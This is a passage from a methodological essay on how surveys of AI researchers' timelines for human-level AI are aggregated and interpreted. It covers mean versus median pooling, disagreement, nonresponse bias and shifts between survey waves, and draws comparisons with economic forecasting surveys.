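Adamczewski found some bad fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happens because the fitting procedure measures closeness by the squared difference between probabilities. A five-point miss near 99% counts the same as one near 50%, though it implies a much bigger change in belief. So when a curve can't match all three points, it often matches two of them and fits the 10% or the 90% point poorly.

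He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the group forecast hardly changed. He doesn't fully understand why. One likely reason is that most of the gamma fits were acceptable. Also, changing one person's probability from 90% to 99.98% adds only ten points to a sum over more than a thousand people, so even serious misfits have little effect on the mean.

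### Replacing the mean with the median

Adamczewski's use of the median had a much larger effect. He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, so the last row below reflects both changes. The first two rows use the original method. His rerun of that method puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, close to the published 2116.

| Question and rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
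| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the 80% date for either question alone. This comes from using the median. Merging can't have caused it, because pooling two sets of answers under the same rule gives a date between the two separate dates, and the flexible curves make too little difference to explain it.

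The mean can't reach 80% while more than a fifth of respondents still have probabilities close to zero. For FAOL, it doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median passes 80% as soon as half the respondents do, however sceptical the others are. In the early years, a minority with high probabilities raises the mean but leaves the median unchanged. The median therefore reaches low probabilities later than the mean and high probabilities sooner, which makes the group look more certain about when the event will happen.

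Adamczewski says that switching to the median has a high impact on the numbers, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it mainly for convenience. An analyst can combine respondents' probabilities for each year or their years for each probability, and the two methods usually give different results. With the median they agree, because if half the respondents give at least a 50% chance by 2073, then the same half reach 50% by 2073. The mean of the years is useless here because a few respondents gave extremely distant dates.

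The median has a weakness on FAOL that the table doesn't show. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found a large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The median can fall between the clusters, where few people answered, and a small change in the sample can move it a long way but would barely change the mean.

### A minority and the early dates

News reports often quote the 2023 survey's 10% dates, which are 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Both are earlier than the typical respondent's answer to either version of the question.

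Among respondents asked to name a year, the median answer for a 10% chance of FAOL was 2063, 40 years away. Among those asked for probabilities, the median reached 10% only for 50 years ahead, in 2073. For 20 years ahead, their median answer was 2%, but their mean was 12.3%. At least 15% of them gave 30% or more. Even if those respondents had all said exactly 30% and everyone else had said zero, the mean would have been 4.5%, more than twice the actual median.

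The minority has less effect on the HLMI date. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2028 or 2033, depending on the version of the question, so the combined forecast of 2027 is only slightly early. But the mean chance of HLMI within ten years was still 18.3%, compared with a median of 10%.

This doesn't make the early dates wrong. If a substantial minority of researchers see a real chance of full automation by 2043, people planning for the risk should take that into account, and the mean reflects it. It would also be rash to dismiss the people who gave the earliest answers, since AI solved a long-unsolved mathematical problem about 28 years before the median date. But "researchers think there is a 10% chance by 2037" falsely suggests that the typical researcher thinks so. It is more accurate to write that the *average probability* reaches 10% in 2037.

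### Disagreement and uncertainty

An average forecast of 35% can come from three people who all say 35%, or from people who say 5%, 10% and 90%. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987), Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros used early answers to the Survey of Professional Forecasters to compare how much economists' point forecasts differed with how widely each economist spread probability in a density forecast. The point forecasts usually differed by less than the economists' own uncertainty, so someone who judged the risk by how much forecasters disagreed would have underestimated it.

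When an analyst averages $N$ people's probability distributions with equal weights, the variance of the result has two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i-\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Person $i$ expects the value $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_i$. Suppose one researcher expects HLMI in 2035, give or take five years, and another expects it in 2065, give or take five. The average of their distributions is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of about 16 years, almost all of it from disagreement. Both researchers think HLMI in 2050 is very unlikely. If the analyst instead averaged the years they give for each probability, the result would be 2050, give or take five, and would no longer reflect their disagreement.

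Averaging distributions can also make a group too uncertain. Wang and colleagues explain that even if every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time, the average may not be, because disagreement widens it. This widening helps if individuals are overconfident. According to Bańbura, Brenna and colleagues, the European Central Bank's survey of economists gives good point forecasts but poor density forecasts.

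In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues measured the two parts directly. They asked economists for a low, a middle and a high forecast of several American statistics. They then fitted a distribution to each economist's answers, much as ESPAI does, and divided the variance of the pooled distribution into these two parts.

| Economists' forecast | Share from their own uncertainty | Share from disagreement |
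|---|---|---|
| Growth of output, 2030 | 84% | 16% |
| Growth of output, 2050 | 80% | 20% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 88% | 12% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60% | 40% |

Most of the spread came from individual economists' own uncertainty, but they disagreed much more about jobs in 2050 than in 2030. Karger and colleagues also asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were. Differences in those probabilities accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about how a given amount of progress would affect growth accounted for 16.1%. Some of that 16.1% may be disagreement about AI, because two economists could read the same scenario and imagine different machines.

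The same division works for a yes-or-no event. If $p_i$ is each person's probability and $\bar p$ is the mean,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

For answers of 5%, 10% and 90%, the total variance is 0.228, and disagreement accounts for 0.152 of it, or two-thirds. Among ESPAI respondents asked for probabilities, the mean chance of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%, with 15% of respondents at 4% or below and 15% at 75% or above. That spread suggests a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, which would make disagreement roughly 40% of the total variance. So the published curve reflects disagreement between respondents as well as each respondent's own uncertainty, and if the people at one end have better reasons, an average isn't the best guide.

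### Why a narrow band isn't agreement

Grace and colleagues draw a 95% confidence band around their average curve. It shows how much the average would vary if they surveyed a different random sample of the same kind of people. The usual margin is

$$\pm\,1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers and $n$ is the number of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question, about half of them in the probability version. With a standard deviation of 30 points and 850 people, the margin is about two percentage points. The average of 34.7% is therefore quite precise, even though nearly a third of the respondents gave answers at least 30 points away from it.

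Quadrupling the sample would halve the margin of error even if respondents disagreed just as much. Grace and colleagues explain in their caption that the band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because respondents agreed more. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

He replaces the confidence band with a shaded area showing the middle half of respondents. For 2103, the year his group forecast reaches 80%, that half gave probabilities from 25% to 100%. He also prefers to quote the 20% and 80% dates rather than a single 50% date.

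Nor does the band cover errors that respondents share. If each person's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$, the error variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

If each researcher's date is typically wrong by ten years and the correlation between researchers' errors is 0.5, the average of ten researchers' dates is typically wrong by 7.4 years, and the average of 2,000 by 7.1. AI researchers read the same papers and see the same results, so their errors are probably quite strongly correlated. Nearly all of them expected AI to improve at mathematics more slowly than it did, and surveying thousands more wouldn't have fixed that.

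### Weighting by track record

Some people forecast better than others, so giving the better ones more weight should improve a group forecast. Wang and colleagues cite research that favours averaging only the most accurate members of a crowd, because weak forecasters can make a simple average worse. The 2022 tournament gives some support to a rough version of this, which is to leave out educated members of the public, because they were much less accurate than the other participants.

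Ranking individual AI researchers is much harder. ESPAI's respondents are anonymous and change from wave to wave, so they have no personal records. LEAP's panelists build up records, but many of their short-term questions depend on the same few advances, so ten good forecasts may be little more evidence of skill than one. In the example of the two economists, weights needed about two dozen *independent* results just to break even.

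Wang and colleagues also warn that weights estimated in one period do badly when the pattern being forecast changes. The arrival of HLMI would be such a change. The superforecasters' long record on politics didn't carry over to AI in the 2022 tournament.

Track records are still useful for questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute could calculate weights from LEAP's 2025 and 2026 results, keep them positive and fairly close to equal, and publish a weighted forecast for 2027 beside the unweighted one. A year later, it would know which was more accurate. Weighting HLMI forecasts this way would assume that people who forecast next year's benchmarks well also know more about 2047, and the 2022 tournament gave little reason to believe that. Equal weights are better for HLMI dates, and printing each group's results separately would let readers who trust one group more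 use its forecast.

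## Who answers these surveys, and do they report forecasts or attitudes?

No aggregation rule can make up for people who never answered. If a share $r$ of the people invited to a survey respond, their average answer differs from the average of everyone invited by

$$\bar y_{\text{answered}} - \bar y_{\text{invited}} = (1-r)\,(\bar y_{\text{answered}} - \bar y_{\text{declined}})$$

where $\bar y_{\text{declined}}$ is the average that the people who declined would have given. Suppose they would have put HLMI ten years later than the respondents did. With a 15% response rate, the published date is then 8.5 years too early, and with a 90% response rate it is one year too early. If the two groups agree, a low response rate does no harm. Nobody knows what the people who declined would have said, so survey researchers look for indirect evidence.

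### From telephone to web

By 2024, Michigan's interviewers dialled more than 90 numbers and worked over three hours for each completed interview. Joanne Hsu, the survey's director, gave these figures in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release* (2024), which announced the survey's move to the web. Her team aimed to collect a quarter of April's interviews online, half of May's, three-quarters of June's and all from July.

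The team had run a web version alongside the phone survey since 2017. The two versions of the sentiment index had a correlation of 0.97, but the web readings were often lower. Hsu thinks this is probably because interviewers sound friendly, and people give more cheerful answers to a friendly voice than to a screen.

Economists disagree about how much lower the web readings are. Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi used a statistical model to estimate that the switch to the web had lowered the index by 8.9 points, or more than 11%, according to Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024). Tedeschi pointed out in Axios' *Why one measure of consumer sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024) that other consumer surveys had shown no such drop. Michigan's parallel data suggest a smaller effect, at least in June 2022, the one month that Hsu compares directly, when the index was 50.0 by phone and 46.3 on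 the web.

This matters for the newest record low of 44.8 in May 2026, which is 5.2 points below the official figure for June 2022. In *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (2026), Hsu compares web responses from both months and still finds a new low, but by only 1.5 points. The 2022 web sample was much smaller than the official one, so a difference that small can't show which month was worse. If Cummings and Tedeschi are right, a phone survey in May 2026 would have given about 50 to 54, no lower than in 2022. The University of Michigan publishes the index unadjusted because every method of adjustment has drawbacks, and leaves corrections to researchers.

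The effect also depends on the question. When Michigan asks people how their income will change, the share who say it will stay the same has ranged from 22% to 29% by phone and from 18% to 62% on the web. The two series have a correlation of only 0.14, and Hsu advises users not to join them.

The web survey, however, reaches a more representative mix of counties. The share of Americans living in consistently Democratic counties is about 8 to 10 percentage points higher than the share living in consistently Republican ones. That difference averaged 22 points in the cell phone sample and is less than 10 in the web sample.

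### What repeated interviews do to answers

The New York Fed interviews each household every month for up to a year. Kim and Binder (2023), in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, tested whether the interviews themselves change what people say. They fitted the equation

$$y_{it} = \sum_{s=2}^{12}\beta_s\,\tau_s + \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$y_{it}$ is the inflation that person $i$ expects in month $t$. $\tau_s$ is 1 if this is the person's $s$-th interview and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_i$ is the person's usual level, $\gamma_t$ covers whatever moved everyone's answers that month, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the error. Each $\beta_s$ then measures how far answers have moved from the first interview by the $s$-th. The main results use only people who completed all twelve interviews, so that dropouts couldn't produce the effect.

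Survey respondents lowered their inflation forecasts by 1.2 percentage points after the first interview and by 2.6 points by the twelfth. They also became about a third less uncertain. Most of the change came in the first two months, probably because the questions prompted them to follow inflation news. People with more education or income, who tend to know more about inflation already, changed their answers less.

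The difference was largest in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when new respondents expected inflation of 11.5% on average and repeat respondents expected 2.4%. By the twelfth interview, respondents' forecast errors are 4.3 points smaller, but they no longer represent the public, who have not spent months answering questions about inflation. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (University of Texas, 2025) recommends discarding each respondent's answers after the first interview. That would leave about 150 of the 1,300 monthly respondents and nearly triple the margin of error.

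Kim and Binder found smaller effects in the Michigan survey, where six months pass between interviews. LEAP is closer to the New York Fed's design because its panelists answer questions on AI about once a month. Its experts already follow the subject, so repeated questions probably change their answers little. Its 1,400 members of the public may become unusually well informed, and the Forecasting Research Institute could check this by comparing them with new recruits. ESPAI mostly avoids the problem because it draws a new sample for each wave.

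### Who answered ESPAI

ESPAI's 15% response rate in 2023 is fairly normal for a survey with a long mailing list. Grace cites an analysis that predicts about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a later survey of AI researchers that had a 4% response rate. Surveys that take longer than ESPAI's 15 minutes get lower response rates. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists to a survey that took eight hours on average, and 147 of them (3%) completed it.

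Grace's team offered $50 to a random 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone. Their invitation was vague about the topic, but it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers.

Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't.

| Group | How often they took part | What is known about their answers |
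|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median risk of extremely bad outcomes as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Researchers with 1,000 or more citations | 69% of the average rate | Citation count made no significant difference to HLMI dates |
| People who took their first degree in Asia | 84% of the average rate | Expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else |

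The effect of the last group's lower response rate on the published date can be estimated. People with a first degree in Asia were 39% of those whose HLMI forecasts the team could sort by region. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, they were about 46% of the people invited. Correcting for this seven-point gap would move the HLMI date earlier by about 0.8 years (0.074 × 11 years), which is negligible compared with the effects of wording.

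The citation result is weaker evidence because the team compared four groups of only 53 to 63 people each. The team also compared authors from the two original conferences with those from the four venues added in 2023. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months and their FAOL dates by about six years.

### The critics' case

The objections in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* come mainly from AI researchers who were invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, objecting that some told respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, which many researchers doubt. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how AI would cause it. Margaret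 Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the survey attracts junior people and people keen to make their views known. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement treats AI as a threat to human survival.

Mitchell was right that well-cited researchers answer less often. Dietterich's refusal is more worrying for the dates, because if people who doubt that HLMI is possible tend to decline to answer, the published dates are too early.

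Grace replied in 2025 that there were few chances for this to happen on a large scale. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them (15%) left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2024 she let people who declined explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned disapproval of such research. She also argues that a team trying to please its donors would be unlikely to spend about $100,000 on payments that make the sample less biased.

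Her strongest check is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. The survey's published comparisons of academics with industry staff also cover only good and bad outcomes. Neither check shows that HLMI dates are unbiased, because people may take part out of excitement about AI rather than fear of it.

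Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI will arrive. Even if all of them were certain it would come by 2047, removing them would lower the average probability for that year only from 50% to about 46%, so a small group of enthusiasts can't explain the date. But a mild difference in views between the 15% who answered and the 85% who didn't could still move it by years. The survey team could measure this by paying a random group of invited researchers several hundred dollars each to respond, which would raise the response rate, and comparing their dates with those of the other respondents. Grace has suggested a similar test.

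### Party politics in household answers

Even a representative sample can give answers that aren't forecasts. American households' answers to economic questions depend heavily on whether their party holds the White House. In June 2022, under a Democratic president, the Michigan index was 66.4 among Democrats and 33.0 among Republicans. In May 2026, under a Republican president, it was 32.8 among Democrats and 84.6 among Republicans. According to Stay-At-Home Macro's *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It*, the gap between the parties averaged 55 points over three months in 2026, while the gap between the top and bottom thirds of households by income was 13.

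The economy still affects partisans' sentiment. Axios' *Consumer sentiment dips, especially among Republicans* (2026) reports that early in August 2026 consumer sentiment fell fastest among Republicans and was 19% lower than just before the Iran war. The party gaps largely cancel out in the national figure. Hsu finds that independents alone give almost the same index as the whole sample, and almost the same values for the survey's other headline numbers, including expected inflation.

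Some of the gap may exist because people's economic views affect which party they name. Someone unhappy with prices, for example, may stop calling themselves a Republican. The Michigan survey asks about party only at the end of the interview, and roughly one in five people name a different affiliation when interviewed again.

Inflation expectations have split in the same way. In early 2025, the median Democrat in the Michigan survey expected prices to rise by more than 5% over the next year, while the median Republican expected almost no rise. Prices rose between 2% and 3% over the year to January 2026, so Democrats had guessed too high and Republicans too low. By August 2026 the national median expectation was 4.3%.

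If these answers were sincere forecasts, people should act on them. In *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (2023), Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou found large shifts in expectations along party lines after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but no matching shift in records of household spending. In *The Effect of Consumer Sentiment on Consumption* (2018), Christian Gillitzer and Nalini Prasad found that Australian voters also became more optimistic when their party took office, but that they then bought more cars than supporters of the losing party.

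The American result may arise partly because people use economic questions to cheer for their side. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna paid some Americans for correct answers about economic conditions. The payments reduced the differences between the parties' supporters, so some people knew, or could work out, a more accurate answer than they would have given without payment.

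### One attitude behind many answers

Households may also answer many different questions from a single impression. In *The Inattentive Consumer* (2019), Rupal Kamdar calculated the one number that best summarises each household's answers to the Michigan survey. She calls this number sentiment, and found that it explains much of the variation in the answers. Optimistic households expect higher incomes, lower unemployment and lower inflation, whereas economists usually expect a boom driven by strong demand to raise inflation. So a household's inflation forecast partly expresses whether it thinks times are good.

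An AI timeline could work the same way. A researcher who feels good about the field might give an early date for HLMI, a high chance of good outcomes and a low chance of disaster. The regional differences in ESPAI don't fit this pattern. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave the earliest dates and a median 15% chance of extremely good outcomes, against 10% for North Americans. But their median chance of extinction or a similar disaster was also higher, at 10% against 5%. They seem to expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, which is a belief about the technology more than a mood.

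LEAP's experts don't answer every question from one general attitude toward AI. In the eighth wave, 72.7% expected AI to make people better at solving problems over the next twenty years, and 68.4% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

Comparisons between LEAP's groups look more like Kamdar's result. Superforecasters were the most optimistic about AI's effect on the United States and gave the earliest median date for an AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks. Experts came second on both measures and the public last. Three groups are too few to establish a link, and people who know more about AI may simply be both more hopeful and quicker to expect progress.

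Views on regulation don't seem to follow from forecast dates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* asked AI researchers and American adults the same questions in 2024 about when an AI might have experiences of its own. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, but 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. The survey was about AI with feelings, so the result may not apply to AI that can do people's jobs.

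In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace's team asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could test more directly whether people who want faster progress also give earlier dates.

### Do different groups give different timelines?

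Karger and colleagues put the same question about AI progress by 2030 to four groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Here is the range covered by the middle half of each group:

| Group | Chance of slow progress | Chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 17–60% | 7–20% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 17–60% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 30–66% | 5–15% |
| Public | 20–60% | 5–25% |

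Economists gave rapid progress an average chance of 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Differences within each group are far larger than those between groups, so knowing that someone is an economist doesn't help much in predicting their timeline. The AI specialists were no more bullish than the economists, although many of the specialists worked for AI companies. But the final sample included only 27 company employees, and people willing to spend eight hours on a survey may not be typical of their colleagues.

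The groups differed more about the effects of fast progress. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects American output to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI specialist expects 5.3%. Economists cited slow adoption and the history of earlier technologies, subjects they know more about, which fits the idea that the groups know different things.

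Company leaders differ from all of these groups. Dario Amodei's date for AI that surpasses almost all humans is more than twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' median date for AGI. Leaders gain from early dates, because investors pay for expected growth. They also see new models months before outsiders do. Self-interest doesn't explain everything they say, since Amodei has also warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, which does little to promote his company.

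### Interest or knowledge?

The clearest sign of personal interest in ESPAI's answers is what respondents said about their own jobs. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answer was computing and mathematical jobs, with 91 responses, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. The combined forecast also put the automation of AI researchers later than that of surgeons, and later than HLMI.

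People may want to believe that their own work is hard to replace. They also know that work best, including the parts outsiders never see, so a surgeon might say the same about surgery. A survey of surgeons could separate these two explanations. If surgeons expect their own jobs to be automated last and AI researchers' jobs early, each profession is probably overrating the difficulty of its own work. AI progressed in mathematics and coding sooner than the researchers forecast, which suggests that they overrated the difficulty of part of their work.

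If groups differed only because they knew different things, sharing their knowledge should bring their answers together. In the 2022 tournament, where experts forecast AI better than superforecasters did, participants spent months exchanging arguments, and the organisers paid for persuasive ones. Superforecasters and AI experts still ended far apart on the risk of extinction from AI, and neither side moved much. Timelines may be easier to agree on than risk, but this result suggests that some differences come from background assumptions, such as how readily people expect the world to change, and that more information alone would not remove those differences.

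## What does a shift between two survey waves mean?

The 50% date for HLMI was 13 years earlier in the 2023 wave of ESPAI than in the wave 14 months before. Such a shift can occur because researchers changed their minds, different researchers answered, or the questionnaire changed. If researchers changed their minds, they may have revised their forecasts too little or too much. Economists have developed tests for this using forecasts of inflation and output.

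### Why economists trust a change more than a level

Many faults in a survey are the same every time. Suppose the average opinion of the people surveyed at wave $t$ is $m_t$, and the wording of the question always adds the same error $b$. The survey then reports $y_t = m_t + b$, and the change between two waves is

$$y_{t+1} - y_t = m_{t+1} - m_t$$

Comparing two survey waves cancels out any error they share, so nobody needs to know how large it is. American households usually expect about a percentage point more inflation than they get, so a median answer of 3.6% is a poor forecast. But if the median was 3.0% a year earlier, households now expect more inflation than they did then.

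This works only while $b$ stays the same. It changed when Michigan moved its interviews to the web, and each party's supporters become more or less pessimistic whenever the White House changes hands. The difference between two waves also includes the sampling error of both. If each wave has a margin of error of three points, the difference has a margin of about four.

Some errors multiply the answer instead of adding a fixed number of years to it. For example, asking ESPAI respondents for probabilities instead of years roughly doubles their estimated time to HLMI. If their real estimate fell from 30 years to 20, the probability question would show a fall from 60 to 40, twice as many years. Both are falls of one-third, so it is worth comparing waves in percentages as well as in years.

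### How a good forecast should move

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), William Nordhaus studied how forecasters revise their predictions of one fixed event, such as output growth in a particular year, as that year gets closer. If a forecast already uses everything the forecaster knows, only news can change it, and nobody can predict the direction of news. So past revisions shouldn't help to predict the next one. For the probability $P_t$ that something will happen by a fixed date, the condition is

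$$E_t[P_{t+1}] = P_t$$

where $E_t$ is the average over everything the forecaster thinks may happen next. Someone who puts the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 30%, but expects to say 40% next year, should say 40% now. In most of the forecasts Nordhaus examined, an upward revision tended to follow an upward one. This suggests that forecasters had held back part of their response to the news. Economists' forecasts for recession years, which come down in small steps, show the same fault.

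A forecast can be efficient even if it is revised in the same direction several times in a row. Suppose there is an 80% chance that next year's news raises a forecast of 30% to 35%, and a 20% chance that a serious setback lowers it to 10%. The average of next year's possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 30%, so the current forecast is efficient. If the chance of a rise is 80% every year, there is a 41% chance of four rises in a row.

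The condition applies to probabilities and averages, but it doesn't hold exactly for a 50% date. The 2023 curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI and researchers have learned nothing else, the 50% date should move to the year when the old curve reached 55%, probably five to ten years after 2047. A good forecaster's 50% date therefore moves gradually later in uneventful years and sharply earlier after a breakthrough.

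### Errors that follow revisions

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko turned the idea into a simple regression in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). They took the average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and asked whether its revisions predicted its errors:

$$x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = c + \beta\,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}) + \varepsilon_t$$

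Here $x_{t+h}$ is actual inflation $h$ quarters after quarter $t$, and $F_t x_{t+h}$ is the average forecast of it made in quarter $t$. The left side is the forecast error. The bracket is the revision, the change since the previous quarter's forecast of the same figure. $c$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the error that the revision doesn't predict. If $\beta$ is zero, revisions are the right size on average. A positive $\beta$ means forecasters underreacted, moving in the right direction but by too little, and a negative $\beta$ means they moved too far.

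For inflation over the coming year, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated $\beta$ at about 1.2. If the average forecast rises from 2% to 3%, inflation therefore turns out to be about 4.2% on average. The news justified a rise of 2.2 points, but forecasters raised their average forecast by only 1 point, about 46% of that. They close the same share of the remaining gap each quarter, so they have absorbed 71% of a piece of news after two quarters and 95% after five.

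This kind of underreaction can arise even if no one is stubborn. Forecasters may revise only now and then, so the average mixes new forecasts with old ones. Or they may all revise every quarter but adjust only partly to each new figure, because any single figure may be misleading. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that both explanations lead to the same regression.

News reaches households more slowly. Christopher Carroll, an author of the standard test of sentiment indexes, compared them with economists in *Macroeconomic Expectations of Households and Professional Forecasters* (2003). In his model, some households in each quarter read a news report of what professionals expect and adopt it, while the rest keep their old view:

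$$M_t = \lambda S_t + (1-\lambda) M_{t-1}$$

$M_t$ is the average household forecast, $S_t$ is the professionals' forecast, and $\lambda$ is the share of households that update each quarter. Carroll estimated $\lambda$ at about 0.27, so the typical household updates about once a year. Households' forecasts were closer to the professionals' when newspapers printed more stories about inflation.

### Individuals can overreact while their average underreacts

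In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer ran the same regression on individual forecasters. For most of the series they studied, $\beta$ was negative, meaning that an economist who raised a forecast sharply had usually raised it too far. The economists' average forecast still underreacted.

Both can be true if each forecaster sees a different piece of the evidence. Suppose everyone expects 2% inflation, but it is heading for 4%, and each economist sees an indicator that is right on average but often misleading. Given how unreliable the indicators are, each economist should move their forecast 40% of the way towards their own indicator. Instead, they overreact and move it 50%.

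Each economist overreacts. Over many such episodes, an economist who raises a forecast by one point ends up 0.2 points too high on average, so the individual $\beta$ is $0.4/0.5 - 1 = -0.2$. But the errors in the indicators cancel across the group, so the average indicator is 4%. The average forecast moves only halfway there, to 3%, and is a point too low. The group's $\beta$ is therefore 1, even though each member's is $-0.2$. If the economists had seen one another's indicators, they could have raised their forecasts to nearly 4%.

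This explanation depends on the economists having different information. If they had all looked at the same misleading indicator, its error would not cancel, and the average would have the same $\beta$ of −0.2 as the individuals. AI researchers mostly see the same new models in the same week, so if they individually overreact to a famous release, their average probably overreacts too.

### The ESPAI dates since 2016

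| Wave | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | Years away | FAOL, 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

For the December 2024 wave, the headline from AI Impacts, "sooner than we thought", gives the direction of the change but not its size.

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' summary of the 2022 wave described the timeline as about eight years shorter, but six of those years were just the time between the surveys. The date moved much more in the next 14 months, which included the release of ChatGPT. HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48 years earlier, but the time remaining fell by about 35% in both cases. We would expect this if the occupations wording multiplies people's answers and opinion moved equally in both groups.

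Forecast dates have sometimes moved later between waves. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022. Three of the four occupations that ESPAI asks about (surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson) also had later dates in both 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Of 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates. In an earlier poll, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, which is earlier than ESPAI's first date. But that poll used a much looser definition, so it can't be treated as part of the same series.

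The later dates for some tasks can be explained without a change of opinion about AI. Someone who answered "five years" in both 2016 and 2022 moved their predicted date from 2021 to 2027. Grace's team also kept asking about tasks that AI may already have done, and a respondent who hadn't heard of such a result would name a future year.

### Did the respondents change, or their opinions?

ESPAI draws a fresh sample for each wave, so a change in the forecast dates could reflect a change in who answered. In 2023, only 58% of respondents were authors from the original two publication venues. But their dates were so close to those of respondents from the added venues that including the new group could have moved the HLMI date by only about a month and the FAOL date by two or three years.

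A change in where respondents studied cannot explain the shift either. If the share of respondents with a first degree in Asia, who gave the earliest dates, had grown by ten percentage points, the combined HLMI date would have moved by roughly one year. Even if all respondents had been from this group, it would have moved by at most 11 years.

Other answers are also evidence that the shift didn't come from a new kind of respondent. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three waves, and the median chances of dramatically faster technological progress after HLMI didn't change. Many more AI enthusiasts in the sample would probably have changed these medians too.

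Chance is a bigger problem for FAOL, because fewer people answer that question and its probability curve is so flat. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, the average probability rose by only about half a percentage point a year on its way to 50%, so a survey error of five points would move the 50% date by ten years or more. If the same share of respondents got the FAOL question in each wave, about 100 people answered it in 2016 and 200 in 2022. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 40 points, the difference between those two waves has a margin of error of at least 19 years. The move from 2136 to 2164 may therefore be mostly noise.

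The raw answers support this. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first wave, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL were 50, 100 and 200 years. In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100. The median 50% date therefore moved from about 2116 to 2093 over the whole period, similar to the published move from 2136 to 2116.

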